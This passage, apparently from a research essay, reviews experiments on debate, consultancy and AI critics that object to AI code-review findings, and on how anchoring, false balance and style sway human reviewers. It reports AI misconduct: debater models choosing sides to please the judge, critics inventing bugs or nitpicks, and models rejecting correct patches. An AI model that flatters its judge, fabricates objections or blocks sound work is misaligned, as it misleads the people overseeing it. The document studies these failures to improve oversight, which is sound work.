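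The main experiment in the published version tested another kind of help, a list of questions that might expose an error in an answer. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers judged 48 answers by GPT-4, of which 75% were again correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of the freelancers also received the list, which GPT-4 had written. It didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with the list and 74% without it.

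More worryingly, people in both groups were surer of the model's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Some said they had found nothing that disputed it, and one wrote that the "only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". But an unsuccessful search was weak evidence that the model was right. Specialists later judged that when the model was wrong, only 39% of its suggested questions would have led a layperson towards the right answer. A reviewer might make the same mistake if they search for twenty minutes, find no support for the critic's objection, and become almost certain that the AI finding is true.

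### Confidence, votes and AI judges in a larger experiment

The newest and largest of these experiments is reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues asked 507 people to judge one claim each, across ten scientific and technical topics. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Roughly half the people began with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s only funded early research into supersonic flight, when it actually banned supersonic passenger flights.

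Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant. A third group of 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups online. The table compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
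| Before consultancy | 51.3% | 57.4% | 6 points |
| After consultancy | 48.8% | 73.4% | 25 points |
| Before debate | 41.3% | 58.2% | 17 points |
| After debate | 57.6% | 67.9% | 10 points |
| Discussion group, before debate | 52.0% | 56.3% | 4 points |
| Discussion group, after debate | 63.0% | 65.8% | 3 points |
| Discussion group, after discussion | 62.2% | 71.1% | 9 points |

Confidence rose whenever people read or heard more, but accuracy rose with it only after debates. Discussion raised confidence by five points without improving accuracy, the same problem consultancy had. Two maintainers who discuss a finding may likewise become more confident without becoming more likely to be right. The last column is only a rough check on calibration, because one person's overconfidence can cancel out another's underconfidence and because the rating scale had the same weakness as the one in the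 COVID-19 experiment.

People who read debates were overconfident, but their more confident answers were more often right. Overall, 61.3% of their answers were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with at least 75% confidence and 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence. A team that knows these rates can correct for the overconfidence. But only 27.6% of answers reached the 85% cutoff, so a team that relied only on those answers would need another way to decide nearly three quarters of its cases.

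Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three people who had read the same debate but never spoke to one another. Majority votes in the 72 panels were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after them. Weighting votes by confidence raised the second figure to 65.3%, or two more panels out of 72. Independent votes therefore look like a better use of extra reviewers than a meeting, though the gain from weighting them by confidence could easily be chance.

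For AI judges, the effect of reading a debate depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85.3% of the questions correctly before reading a debate and 78.9% afterwards, though the drop may be due to chance. Its average confidence stayed at about 85. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three, and when the researchers forced panels of identical models to agree, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

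On programming tasks, debate could make an AI judge much more likely to endorse wrong solutions. Elasky and Nakasako had GPT-5 models propose solutions and argue for them. The judge endorsed 30% of the wrong solutions when it saw them without arguments, and 90% after a debate in which both sides proposed a solution.

### Why the results disagree

The three experiments differ in several ways, any of which might explain why debate helped in two of them and two-sided arguments did not help in the third.

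| | Rahman and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues, 192 people | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lone AI was right | Half the time | Three quarters of the time | Half the time |
| Whether people who saw both sides could learn the AI's own answer | No | Yes, by asking | No |
| Accuracy at the start | 63% | 55% | 41% |
| What two-sided arguments had to beat | Consultancy | Free conversation with the AI | Consultancy |
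| Confidence with both sides | Better calibrated | Worse Brier score | Smaller overconfidence |

**How often the AI is right.** A consultant who is right half the time is no better than a coin, so any doubt that an opposing argument creates costs nothing on average. The COVID-19 data make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Judges were right about 84% of the time after talking with a consultant who argued for the right answer, and about 37% after talking with one who argued for the wrong answer. Mixing the two equally gives the published accuracy of about 60%, ten points below debate. But if the consultant had been right three quarters of the time, as in the experiment with GPT-3.5, the same rates would give

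$$0.75 \times 0.84 + 0.25 \times 0.37 \approx 0.72,$$

slightly above the 70% that judges reached with debate. The two would draw level with a consultant who was right about 70% of the time. People who knew that their consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, which would change both rates, so this is an estimate and not a result. Still, the whole of debate's advantage in accuracy could disappear without any change in how people reason.

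Talking with a lone adviser makes people more confident. When the adviser is right half the time, the extra confidence is mostly unwarranted and makes their Brier score much worse. When it is right three quarters of the time, much of the confidence is justified, and an opposing argument that removes it can do harm. This is like the break-even precision for decisions, above which a display that makes people warier lowers their accuracy.

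**Whether people know the AI's answer.** Unlike a debate judge, a reviewer knows which answer the AI favours. The people who talked with GPT-3.5 could find out by pressing a button to ask it the question directly. The opposing arguments still seem to have influenced them, because people who read both arguments moved towards the model's answer less than the others did, and did better when it was wrong. However, reading both arguments didn't improve the Brier score. Nobody has varied whether people know the AI's answer while holding its accuracy fixed, so the separate effect of knowing the answer is unknown.

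In the largest experiment, debate raised accuracy by 24 points among people who started with a false general belief and by 9 points among the others. The first group started at 20%, so it had more room to improve. The 92 debate readers as a whole started at 41% and gained sixteen points, nine of which they would have gained by answering with coin tosses. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably better than a coin toss or than the 48.8% of those who had a consultant. Debate did correct mistaken people here, but the result is weak evidence about people who start with no opinion.

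The COVID-19 experiment supports that reading only in part. Sceptics and people with mainstream views both gained seven points from debate, but the sceptics' initial answers to the specific claims were nearly as accurate as everyone else's. Someone can hold an unorthodox view of a subject and still be right about a particular claim. Most people who talked with GPT-3.5 about Lojban or the law of evidence were close to guessing at first, so they had few firm errors for an opposing argument to correct. A reviewer opening an unfamiliar file is in a similar position. A maintainer who is wrongly sure that the refund code is safe does have a firm error, but the argument that might correct it is the original finding, not the critic's attack on it.

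Consultancy is a useful test of whether an arrangement can withstand a misleading adviser, but nobody would deploy an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. The practical alternative is to believe an AI that gives the answer it thinks is right, and even the favourable results look weak compared with that. In the largest experiment, Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than the one that wrote the debates, answered 85% of the questions correctly on its own, compared with 58% for people who had read a debate. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, accepting the model's answer every time would have been right 75% of the time, and neither group of people did better.

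Recchia and colleagues therefore want future experiments to use an AI arguing for its own preferred answer as the baseline. They knew of no published test with a leading model in which human judges given any such help had beaten that baseline. They also reexamined transcripts from an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged fewer messages with the model were right more often. That fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. This strategy involves little scrutiny of the model's reasoning and works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

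The AI's accuracy and the choice of baseline explain much of the disagreement over accuracy, and probably a good part of the disagreement over confidence. In both respects, a reviewer of surviving findings is closer to the people who talked with GPT-3.5. Most surviving findings should be true if the critic is any good. The reviewer also knows the AI's verdict and could accept every finding. Attaching a bare counterargument will therefore most likely make reviewers trust findings less, with some benefit on the false ones and no overall improvement in calibration.

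That prediction is based on evidence about laypeople, an old model and arguments that nobody had answered. Reviewers' confidence might be more accurate than predicted if each counterargument had an accurate label recording what happened to it, because reviewers could then base their confidence on more than how persuasive each paragraph sounds.

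## How counterarguments anchor and bias a reader

A counterargument can change a reviewer's mind for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right. The reviewer may read it too early, mistake good writing for good reasoning, or doubt a finding only because an objection appears beside it. Psychologists have mostly studied these influences one at a time, on tasks such as pricing a car or marking schoolwork, so applying their results to AI findings takes some guesswork.

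### Anchoring on the critic's objection

Anchoring affects even experts who have the evidence in front of them. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers, most of whom had worked in the trade for over ten years. He told some that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others that he thought it should sell for 5,000, then asked what it was really worth. They could all inspect the car. Among the half who gave their estimate straight away, those who heard the low price said 2,520 marks on average, and those who heard the high price said 3,563.

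The three psychologists attribute the effect to the facts people look for. Someone who hears "5,000 marks" considers whether that could be right and thinks of facts that fit, such as a clean interior. Those facts then come to mind most easily when the person forms an estimate. The same process could lead a reviewer who has read about the row lock to look for a lock, find one and stop there. Trying harder doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In earlier research the psychologists describe, neither a prize for accuracy nor an explicit warning about the anchor reduced it.

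Some of this pull is reasonable, because advice often contains information. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI system's estimate and then gave a final one. Without time pressure, their first estimate had a weight of 0.57 in the final answer and the AI's had a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Giving a second opinion a weight of 0.41 isn't necessarily a mistake, but the increase under time pressure is harder to defend, since the advice presumably got no better. A maintainer with forty findings to review is under similar time pressure.

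*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to adversarial review, which is also the smallest. It used one submission that a machine-learning conference had rejected. The four original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four new people all received the same ChatGPT critique, which listed the submission's strengths and weaknesses without scoring it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, showing almost none of the original reviewers' sharp disagreement. On the conference's scale, 5 is just below the line for acceptance and 6 is just above it.

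Results from four people and one paper show very little. Two of the four never opened the paper, so their scores may be close only because both relied on the same critique. The critique also covered strengths, which a critic's objection to a finding would not. Wang and colleagues call anchoring only "one possible explanation" for the narrower range of scores.

If the effect is real, it matters most to teams that ask several people to judge each finding. Three reviewers who start from the same counterargument are likely to make the same mistakes, so their majority vote is less reliable than that of three independent reviewers. A team could look for anchoring in its records. Reviewers would agree more often when they had read the counterargument, including on verdicts that later proved wrong, and their written reasons would discuss only the lines of code that the critic cited.

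### Curing one anchor with another

The finding may already have anchored the reviewer by the time they read the counterargument. The car experiment suggests that an objection could weaken that anchor. The other half of the experts had to give reasons against the suggested price before making their estimates.

| Price the experimenter suggested | Estimate given straight away | Estimate after giving reasons against the price |
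|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap between the two groups | 1,043 | 347 |

Thinking of reasons against the anchor, a method called considering the opposite, removed two thirds of the gap. This is the best argument for expecting a critic to improve reviewers' judgment. But the experts thought of the reasons themselves, and how many they found depended on the price. On average they gave 2.67 reasons why 5,000 marks was too high but only 1.33 why 2,800 marks was too low, probably because the lower price was close to what they thought the car was worth. Struggling to find reasons was a clue that the price was about right, and reviewers lose that clue when a critic objects to every finding.

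In a second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students how likely it was that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, would win the next election, and asked a similar question about an opposition politician. Each question began with an anchor of 20% or 80%, which the students believed was random. Some students then listed three arguments for the outcome, some listed three against it, and the rest listed none.

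Estimates rose by 0.65 standard deviations when the anchor went from low to high, and by 0.97 when the listed arguments went from against to for. The two effects added together. Listing arguments did not reliably change the strength of the anchor, but 31 students were too few to rule out such a change.

Considering the opposite may push an estimate in the other direction without removing the anchor, which helps only someone whose estimate was already off. Suppose 75% of surviving findings are true, and an uninformative counterargument lowers any reviewer's confidence by 15 percentage points. A reviewer whom the finding had made 90% confident drops to the correct 75%, but one who was already at 75% drops to 60%. The psychologists warn in a note that people who correct for a bias they don't have can spoil an accurate judgment.

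Whether a counterargument reduces or increases bias therefore depends on how much reviewers would trust the finding without it. It would increase bias in people who already give AI advice too little weight, as many did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. It should be more helpful to a reviewer who hasn't looked at the code and is inclined to believe the finding.

### The first word and the last word

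Two results on order seem to conflict. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary and a set of user reviews, then rated their attitude and their intention to buy. The AI summary had more influence on people who read it first, while the user reviews had about the same influence in either position.

Debates seem to favour whoever speaks last. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had language models debate 145 questions in two formats. In the simultaneous format, both debaters wrote each round without seeing the other's new argument. In the sequential format, the second debater could read the first one's new argument before replying. The sequential format significantly favoured the second debater, who had an extra chance to attack and made the final statement.

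The judge in those debates was a small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the questions were mostly moral dilemmas with no correct answer. So the result doesn't show that people have the same bias, or that the bias makes anyone less accurate. The design may also have exaggerated the advantage. In each sequential debate, one model chose a side and the other had to argue the opposite. Models often chose the side that seemed likely to please the judge instead of the one they had favoured beforehand, and they were less persuasive when arguing against their earlier view. If the model that chose also spoke first, it may have lost some debates because it was arguing against its earlier view.

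The two results can both hold. A summary that people read before the evidence affects how they read the evidence, and the final statement in an argument has an advantage because it goes unanswered. In the double-refund example, a reviewer might read the finding, then the objection about the row lock, and then the code. The critic then has both advantages, because its objection goes unanswered and is read before the code. If the reply about where the lock ends comes between the objection and the code, the finding's side has both advantages instead.

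Order may matter less in practice than in experiments, since a reviewer can scroll back or go straight to the code. But a team that always uses the same layout can't tell from its records whether the order biases its reviewers. It would have to show some reviewers the texts in a different order and compare acceptance rates.

### Persuasive style and length

People tend to treat fluent, detailed writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so their fluency is not a reliable sign. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

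Style alone appears to matter less than one might fear. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and all but one group also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations were similar in length, so the comparison mainly tested style.

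None of the explanations changed people's accuracy, and none showed any sign of changing how well confidence matched accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The somewhat persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect. The increase tapered off with the extremely persuasive version, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. The extremely persuasive version also made people take longer to decide.

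The plain explanation made people follow the AI more than the hard sell did. Telling the critic to avoid dramatic language will therefore not remove the problem, and might make the critic more convincing.

In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues also looked at when people followed the AI more. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why accuracy stayed the same. In another unplanned analysis, they counted the people who did better than the AI. This was 30% of those who saw only predictions and 31% of those who saw neutral explanations, but 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups. These differences could be due to chance.

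These explanations supported the AI's prediction, while a counterargument opposes an AI's finding. If prose has the same effect in both cases, counterarguments will make reviewers reject more true findings as well as false ones. The participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which reviewers seldom do, so a harmful effect of style could be larger in real review.

The effect of a counterargument's length on reviewers should be easier to detect than the effect of its style. A critic will probably write more about complicated code, whether or not the finding is true. If reviewers more often reject findings with long counterarguments, even among findings that later prove true, they are probably reacting to the amount of text.

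### False balance

If every finding has one objection beside it, the screen looks the same whether 95% or 55% of the findings are true. Journalists call a similar problem false balance, where quoting one scientist on each side can make a settled question seem open.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this happens even when people have the exact numbers. Participants saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed and negative reviews, then estimated its overall score out of 100 on a review website. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. These participants knew how the excerpts had been chosen, so they had no good reason to treat the two critics as typical.

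The excerpts still made people's ratings distinguish less clearly between good and mediocre films. In the first of three experiments, the average estimate fell from 90.0 to 88.4 for good films and from 54.6 to 54.1 for mediocre ones. On Koehler's standardised measure of how well people separated the two groups, the effect was 0.29 standard deviations. It was 0.35 in the second experiment and 0.59 in the third, in which people had to pay attention to each excerpt because they had to rate it.

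Koehler acknowledges that these effects were not large, and a drop of 1.6 points out of 100 would hardly matter to a reviewer. But the excerpts had a much stronger effect on how much people thought the critics agreed. In a later experiment on economic policy, people who read two opposing comments were also less likely to think experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where nearly all experts did agree. A reviewer might similarly remember that 90% of findings are true and still feel that a disputed finding is too uncertain to act on.

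Koehler suggests several possible causes without testing which is right:

- People may fail to allow for how someone selected a comment.
- Seeing two sides may pull their estimates towards 50%.
- Conflict may make them feel generally unsure.
- Two comments that cancel out may dilute the more useful numbers.

If an adversarial model is instructed to object to every finding, reviewers may read its objection as a sign that something is wrong with the finding, even though the model objected because of its instructions.

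There is evidence that the effect can be reduced. In three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp (2021), contrarian views lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when the mainstream view appeared alongside. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. But people gave contrarians less weight after reading a statement that emphasised the consensus, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. Koehler's participants had exact counts, which did not fully protect them. A plain statement may work better than a table of numbers, or it may help to read the statement after the opposing views. The experiments can't settle which, because they also differed in subject and in what people had to judge.

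Suppose a team's code-review model is nearly always right about missing permission checks but often wrong about timing bugs. When reviewers see counterarguments beside the findings, false balance would bring their confidence in the two kinds closer together. This would mainly harm the review of permission findings, because reviewers' confidence in those has further to fall.

### Harsh and lenient judgments

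People may defer more to an AI that is too strict than to one that is too generous. The best evidence comes from *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), in which 1,339 Greek teachers were asked to check a grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved an 8 for half the teachers and a 2 for the other half. The grade supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which answers were right and wrong, so the correct grade was easy to work out.

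The table shows the average difference between the teachers' own grades and the correct grade. A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been off by 3 points.

| | Grade labelled as a colleague's | Grade labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the grade was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, but the label made no reliable difference when the grade was too generous. Teachers still left larger errors in the generous grades than in the harsh ones under both labels.

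Goulas and colleagues think teachers see a strict AI as competent. Their statistical analysis links much of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was, but the teachers answered that question after grading, so their answers may partly justify what they had just done. The teachers also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both cases, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. Perceived competence therefore doesn't easily explain why they deferred to the AI more.

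In adversarial review, either text can seem like the harsh judgment. The double-refund finding is harsh on the programmer, while the critic's objection is lenient towards the code but harsh on the finding. Reviewers might therefore lean towards the finding if they see their job as judging code, or towards the critic if they see it as checking an AI's work. Both texts also come from an AI, so any effect of the AI label could cancel out.

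Disputes about severity are a closer match, because a severity score resembles a grade. Agarwal's critics nearly always lowered the score, and the teachers showed no extra deference to AI in that lenient direction. A critic that raised scores might be harder to overrule. To check, a team would need cases where it later learned the correct severity. It could then compare how often reviewers had reversed the critic's mistaken increases and its mistaken reductions.

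### Reading the same critic all day

Most of these experiments were short, so they can't show how a reviewer will react to the hundredth objection from the same critic. The car experts priced one car, and each teacher graded one piece of work. The film raters judged ten films, and the people who saw persuasive explanations made 26 predictions, including practice.

A reviewer may pick up the critic's habits. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes experiments set in a medical context in which people also picked up an AI's biases. A reviewer who has read fifty objections about row locks may start dismissing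 other timing bugs for the same reason, even when the critic never raised that objection.

Warnings about AI errors reduced this transfer of bias, although warnings had failed against anchoring in the older research. This may be because people can respond to a warning about AI errors by checking the advice more carefully, whereas to adjust an estimate for an anchor, they need to know how far it has moved them, and they usually don't.

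The other possibility is habituation, where people respond less to something that keeps recurring. A critic that objects to every finding gives reviewers good reason to stop reading closely, especially if its wording hardly changes. Habituation would weaken anchoring and the effects of style, but reviewers would also miss the occasional correct objection. False balance might persist, since it only requires reviewers to notice that an objection exists.

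A hypothetical calculation, using the earlier example of 48 surviving findings, 36 of them true, and reviewers with a 70% acceptance threshold, shows how much the results of these combinations could differ. Suppose a biased reviewer cuts the odds by a further 40% whenever an objection appears.

| Reviewer | Confidence, strong counterargument | Confidence, weak counterargument | Findings accepted |
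|---|---|---|---|
| Reads closely, no bias | 55% | 83% | About 35, of which 6 are false |
| Reads closely, marks down every disputed finding | 42% | 74% | The same 35 |
| Ignores counterarguments | 75% | 75% | All 48, of which 12 are false |
| Stops reading but still marks down every disputed finding | 64% | 64% | None |

The bias changes no decisions in the second row, because 74% is still above the threshold. The same bias makes the reviewer in the last row reject all 36 true findings. One reviewer could move from the second row to either of the last two within a day, and the day's average acceptance rate might still look normal.

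The warning sign of habituation is a shrinking difference between how reviewers treat findings with strong counterarguments and findings with weak ones. Faster decisions alone don't prove it, because people also speed up as they get to know the code. If the difference shrinks while reviewers accept findings more often, they have probably begun to ignore the critic. If they accept findings less often instead, they may be rejecting them because an objection is present, regardless of its quality.

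## When the counterargument itself is wrong or trivial

Most counterarguments that reach a reviewer argue for a false conclusion. If 75% of surviving findings are true, three out of four counterarguments try to refute something true. Improving the first model or the filter raises that share, because fewer false findings survive. These counterarguments can still contain true statements, such as that the refund function locks the row. But nobody can write a sound refutation of a true finding, so a critic told to refute one will write an argument that is unsound or doesn't refute the finding.

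### Why a critic objects to a true finding

Training can push a model the same way the instruction does. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors created most of the training examples by inserting subtle bugs into the code, so CriticGPT was trained mainly on code that contained a bug.

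Asking a model for reasons can also make it reject more correct work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 programming tasks and asked whether each solution met its requirement. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 184 correct solutions. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, it wrongly rejected 451. The prompt asked for these only if the answer was no, so mentioning a fix may encourage a model to find faults.

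The models in that experiment are now old, but the problem is awkward for adversarial review because the team wants to show reviewers the critic's reasoning. The team might avoid the effect by asking for the verdict in one call and the reasoning in another.

### Four faults

A bad counterargument can fail in several ways. Each objection below is aimed at the double-refund finding.

| Fault | Objection | Why it fails |
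|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The database allows only one refund per order | The database has no such rule |
| True but irrelevant | Only logged-in customers can request refunds | A logged-in customer can send two requests |
| Trivial | The finding gives the wrong line number for the status check | Correcting the number leaves the bug in place |
| Attack on a different claim | The function can't refund an order that nobody paid for | The finding is about paid orders |

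A reviewer can catch all of these by asking whether the objection is true and, if so, whether it makes the finding false. Checking the code usually answers the first question and exposes the invented rule. The other three objections are accurate, so checking their facts makes them look more convincing. The objection that attacks a different claim is probably the easiest to fall for, because it correctly refutes something nobody reported.

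### From invented bugs to unimportant ones

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about fifty minutes on each critique. But its critiques contained invented bugs and nitpicks ("small complaints that are unhelpful") far more often than the contractors' did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to include a spurious one.

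Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than critiques that people wrote alone. So people can filter out some bad objections, but not all. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after seeing an invented problem.

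In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in answers that one person had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, a second person who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. CriticGPT therefore seems to have found real faults that people had missed, but about three quarters of its objections didn't reveal a serious problem.

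The older experiment by Saunders and colleagues also suggests that people filter critiques. Labellers could choose which of the model's critiques to adopt. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the resulting critiques valid, compared with 73% when labellers worked alone. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Across all summaries, though, critiques that the labellers rated as minor increased the most.

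In a more recent study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI models. The last column of the table below shows the share of criticisms that were correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

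| Source of the criticism | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's top-rated human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Paper's lowest-rated human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but they didn't nitpick more. One likely reason is that each model could make at most five criticisms per paper, so it had to choose, while the human reviewers had no limit.

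The scientists also wrote comments, and the researchers sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviews into 16 recurring weaknesses. The five most common were:

- ignoring what is normal in the field (54 comments)
- making demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46)
- saying that something was missing when the paper contained it (37)
- repeating what the other AI reviewers said (28)
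- being vague or wordy, with no clear recommendation (24)

In one example of the first kind, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not giving enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. That was true, but the expert replied that CERN keeps such material internal and doesn't expect authors to release it. In an example of the third kind, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper described its correction for that bias in lines 489 to 496. A reviewer can catch Claude's mistake by searching the paper, but needs to know the field to catch GPT-5.2's.

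Getting the same objection from several models adds less support than it seems to. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers, and found that 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. These figures exaggerate the difference because the human reviews contained about twice as many criticisms. For example, two lists of four criticisms that share two points have 2 matches in 16 pairs (12.5%), while two lists of nine that share two have 2 in 81 (2.5%). But the number of criticisms alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

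Newer models also seem to give small details more weight than people do. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had four recent models review conference papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. On the papers used for comparison with human reviews, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew on the appendix, compared with 8.4% of those listed by people who had reviewed other papers with long appendices between 2020 and 2023. Most of the models' criticisms that involved the appendix also involved the main text, and only 14% of all their criticisms rested on the appendix alone.

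A typical criticism was that an equation gave a term one weight in the main text and another in the appendix. Ghosh and colleagues think such criticisms are often valid but remote from a paper's central idea. They did not measure how many were correct, and an error in an appendix can still matter. In code review, a critic might similarly dispute the double refund because an old comment in a test file describes the lock differently.

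A point can be correct without being worth acting on. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 software projects for bugs. Judges considered about 85% of the reported bugs real, but under 9% matched anything the maintainers fixed in the following 18 months. Some of the others may have gone unfixed because nobody noticed them, so the unfixed share may overstate how many were unimportant.

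*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a critic's work. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 patches for reported bugs at three levels of effort, and could run tests before deciding. They rejected a correct patch 27 times. In 18 of those cases the model named a real defect that the project's official fix also has, and in five it named a real defect unrelated to the reported bug. It described a defect that doesn't occur in only one case. Other models sorted these cases and no person checked the results, so the exact counts are uncertain.

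Models still invent facts, especially weaker ones. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a model that rejected the correct answer to a geometry problem, 17, by citing a theorem that didn't support its objection. The model that had solved the problem accepted the objection and changed its answer to 7. But with strong critics that can read files and run tests, a reviewer should now expect more true but irrelevant objections than made-up ones. These studies examined criticism of code and papers, so the proportions may differ for critics that attack findings.

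### One refund, two objections

Suppose the critic's new objection to the double refund is that the function sends the order number to the payment provider as an idempotency key, a label that tells the provider to treat repeated requests as one. Two simultaneous requests would then produce only one payment. In another version, the objection is that the second refund fails because the refunds table allows only one row per order, but there is no refunds table.

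Both objections sound equally competent, but a reviewer can check them.

| Check | Idempotency key | One row per order |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited code exist? | Yes, the call to the provider includes a key | No, a search finds no refunds table |
| Does it do what the critic says? | Yes, the key is the order number, so both requests send the same one | There is nothing to read |
| If the objection were true, would the finding be false? | Yes, the provider would pay once | No, the function sends the money before it writes to the database |
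| What would a test show? | Two requests to the provider's test system, one payment | Two requests, two payments |

The reviewer needs to make all of these checks before accepting the sound objection. If the function built the key from the time of the request, the two keys would differ and the customer would be paid twice. The reviewer should also look up how long the provider stores a key. If all the checks pass, the claim that customers can be paid twice is false, although the badly placed lock may still be worth fixing.

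The invented objection fails the third check before the reviewer opens the database, because a rule that blocks the second write can't recall money that has already left. Asking what would follow if the objection were true is a good first step because it takes a minute and sometimes makes the search unnecessary.

### Allowing "no serious objection"

The simplest remedy is to let the critic report that it has no serious objection. It then doesn't have to invent one, and the absence of an objection becomes informative. Shen and colleagues allowed the models they tested to pass a patch, and instructed them to reject one only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Across all models and effort levels, the models rejected 27 of 315 correct patches, or 9%.

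But they also passed 290 of 495 wrong ones, or 59%. These patches were hard to judge, since all but a few had passed one set of tests and failed a stricter one. If a critic had the same rates on findings that are 75% likely to be true, the odds after each answer would be

$$3 \times \frac{0.91}{0.59} \approx 4.7 \quad \text{(no objection)}, \qquad 3 \times \frac{0.09}{0.41} \approx 0.6 \quad \text{(an objection)}.$$

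A finding would be 82% likely to be true without an objection and 38% likely with one. An objection from such a critic deserves serious attention, but the absence of one is only mildly reassuring.

The danger is that the critic will stop producing real counterarguments. The weakest model in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* often restated the argument it was supposed to check and declared it correct. Saunders and colleagues used separate scores for whether an answer had a flaw and whether a critique was good, which could guard against this problem. A team could require a counterargument every time and show it to reviewers only when both scores are high, but this would depend on the scores being accurate.

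If the critic may raise several objections, a maximum number works better than a required number. In an automated test by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, GPT-5.4 could make up to 15 criticisms of each paper but made about seven on average, and an AI judge accepted 95% of them as correct, significant and well supported.

### Requiring evidence

A team can also require each objection to cite a quotation, a line of code or a test result, which makes invented facts easier to catch. This isn't enough by itself, because a model can quote a real line and misdescribe what it does. CriticGPT attached every comment to a quoted passage and still invented bugs.

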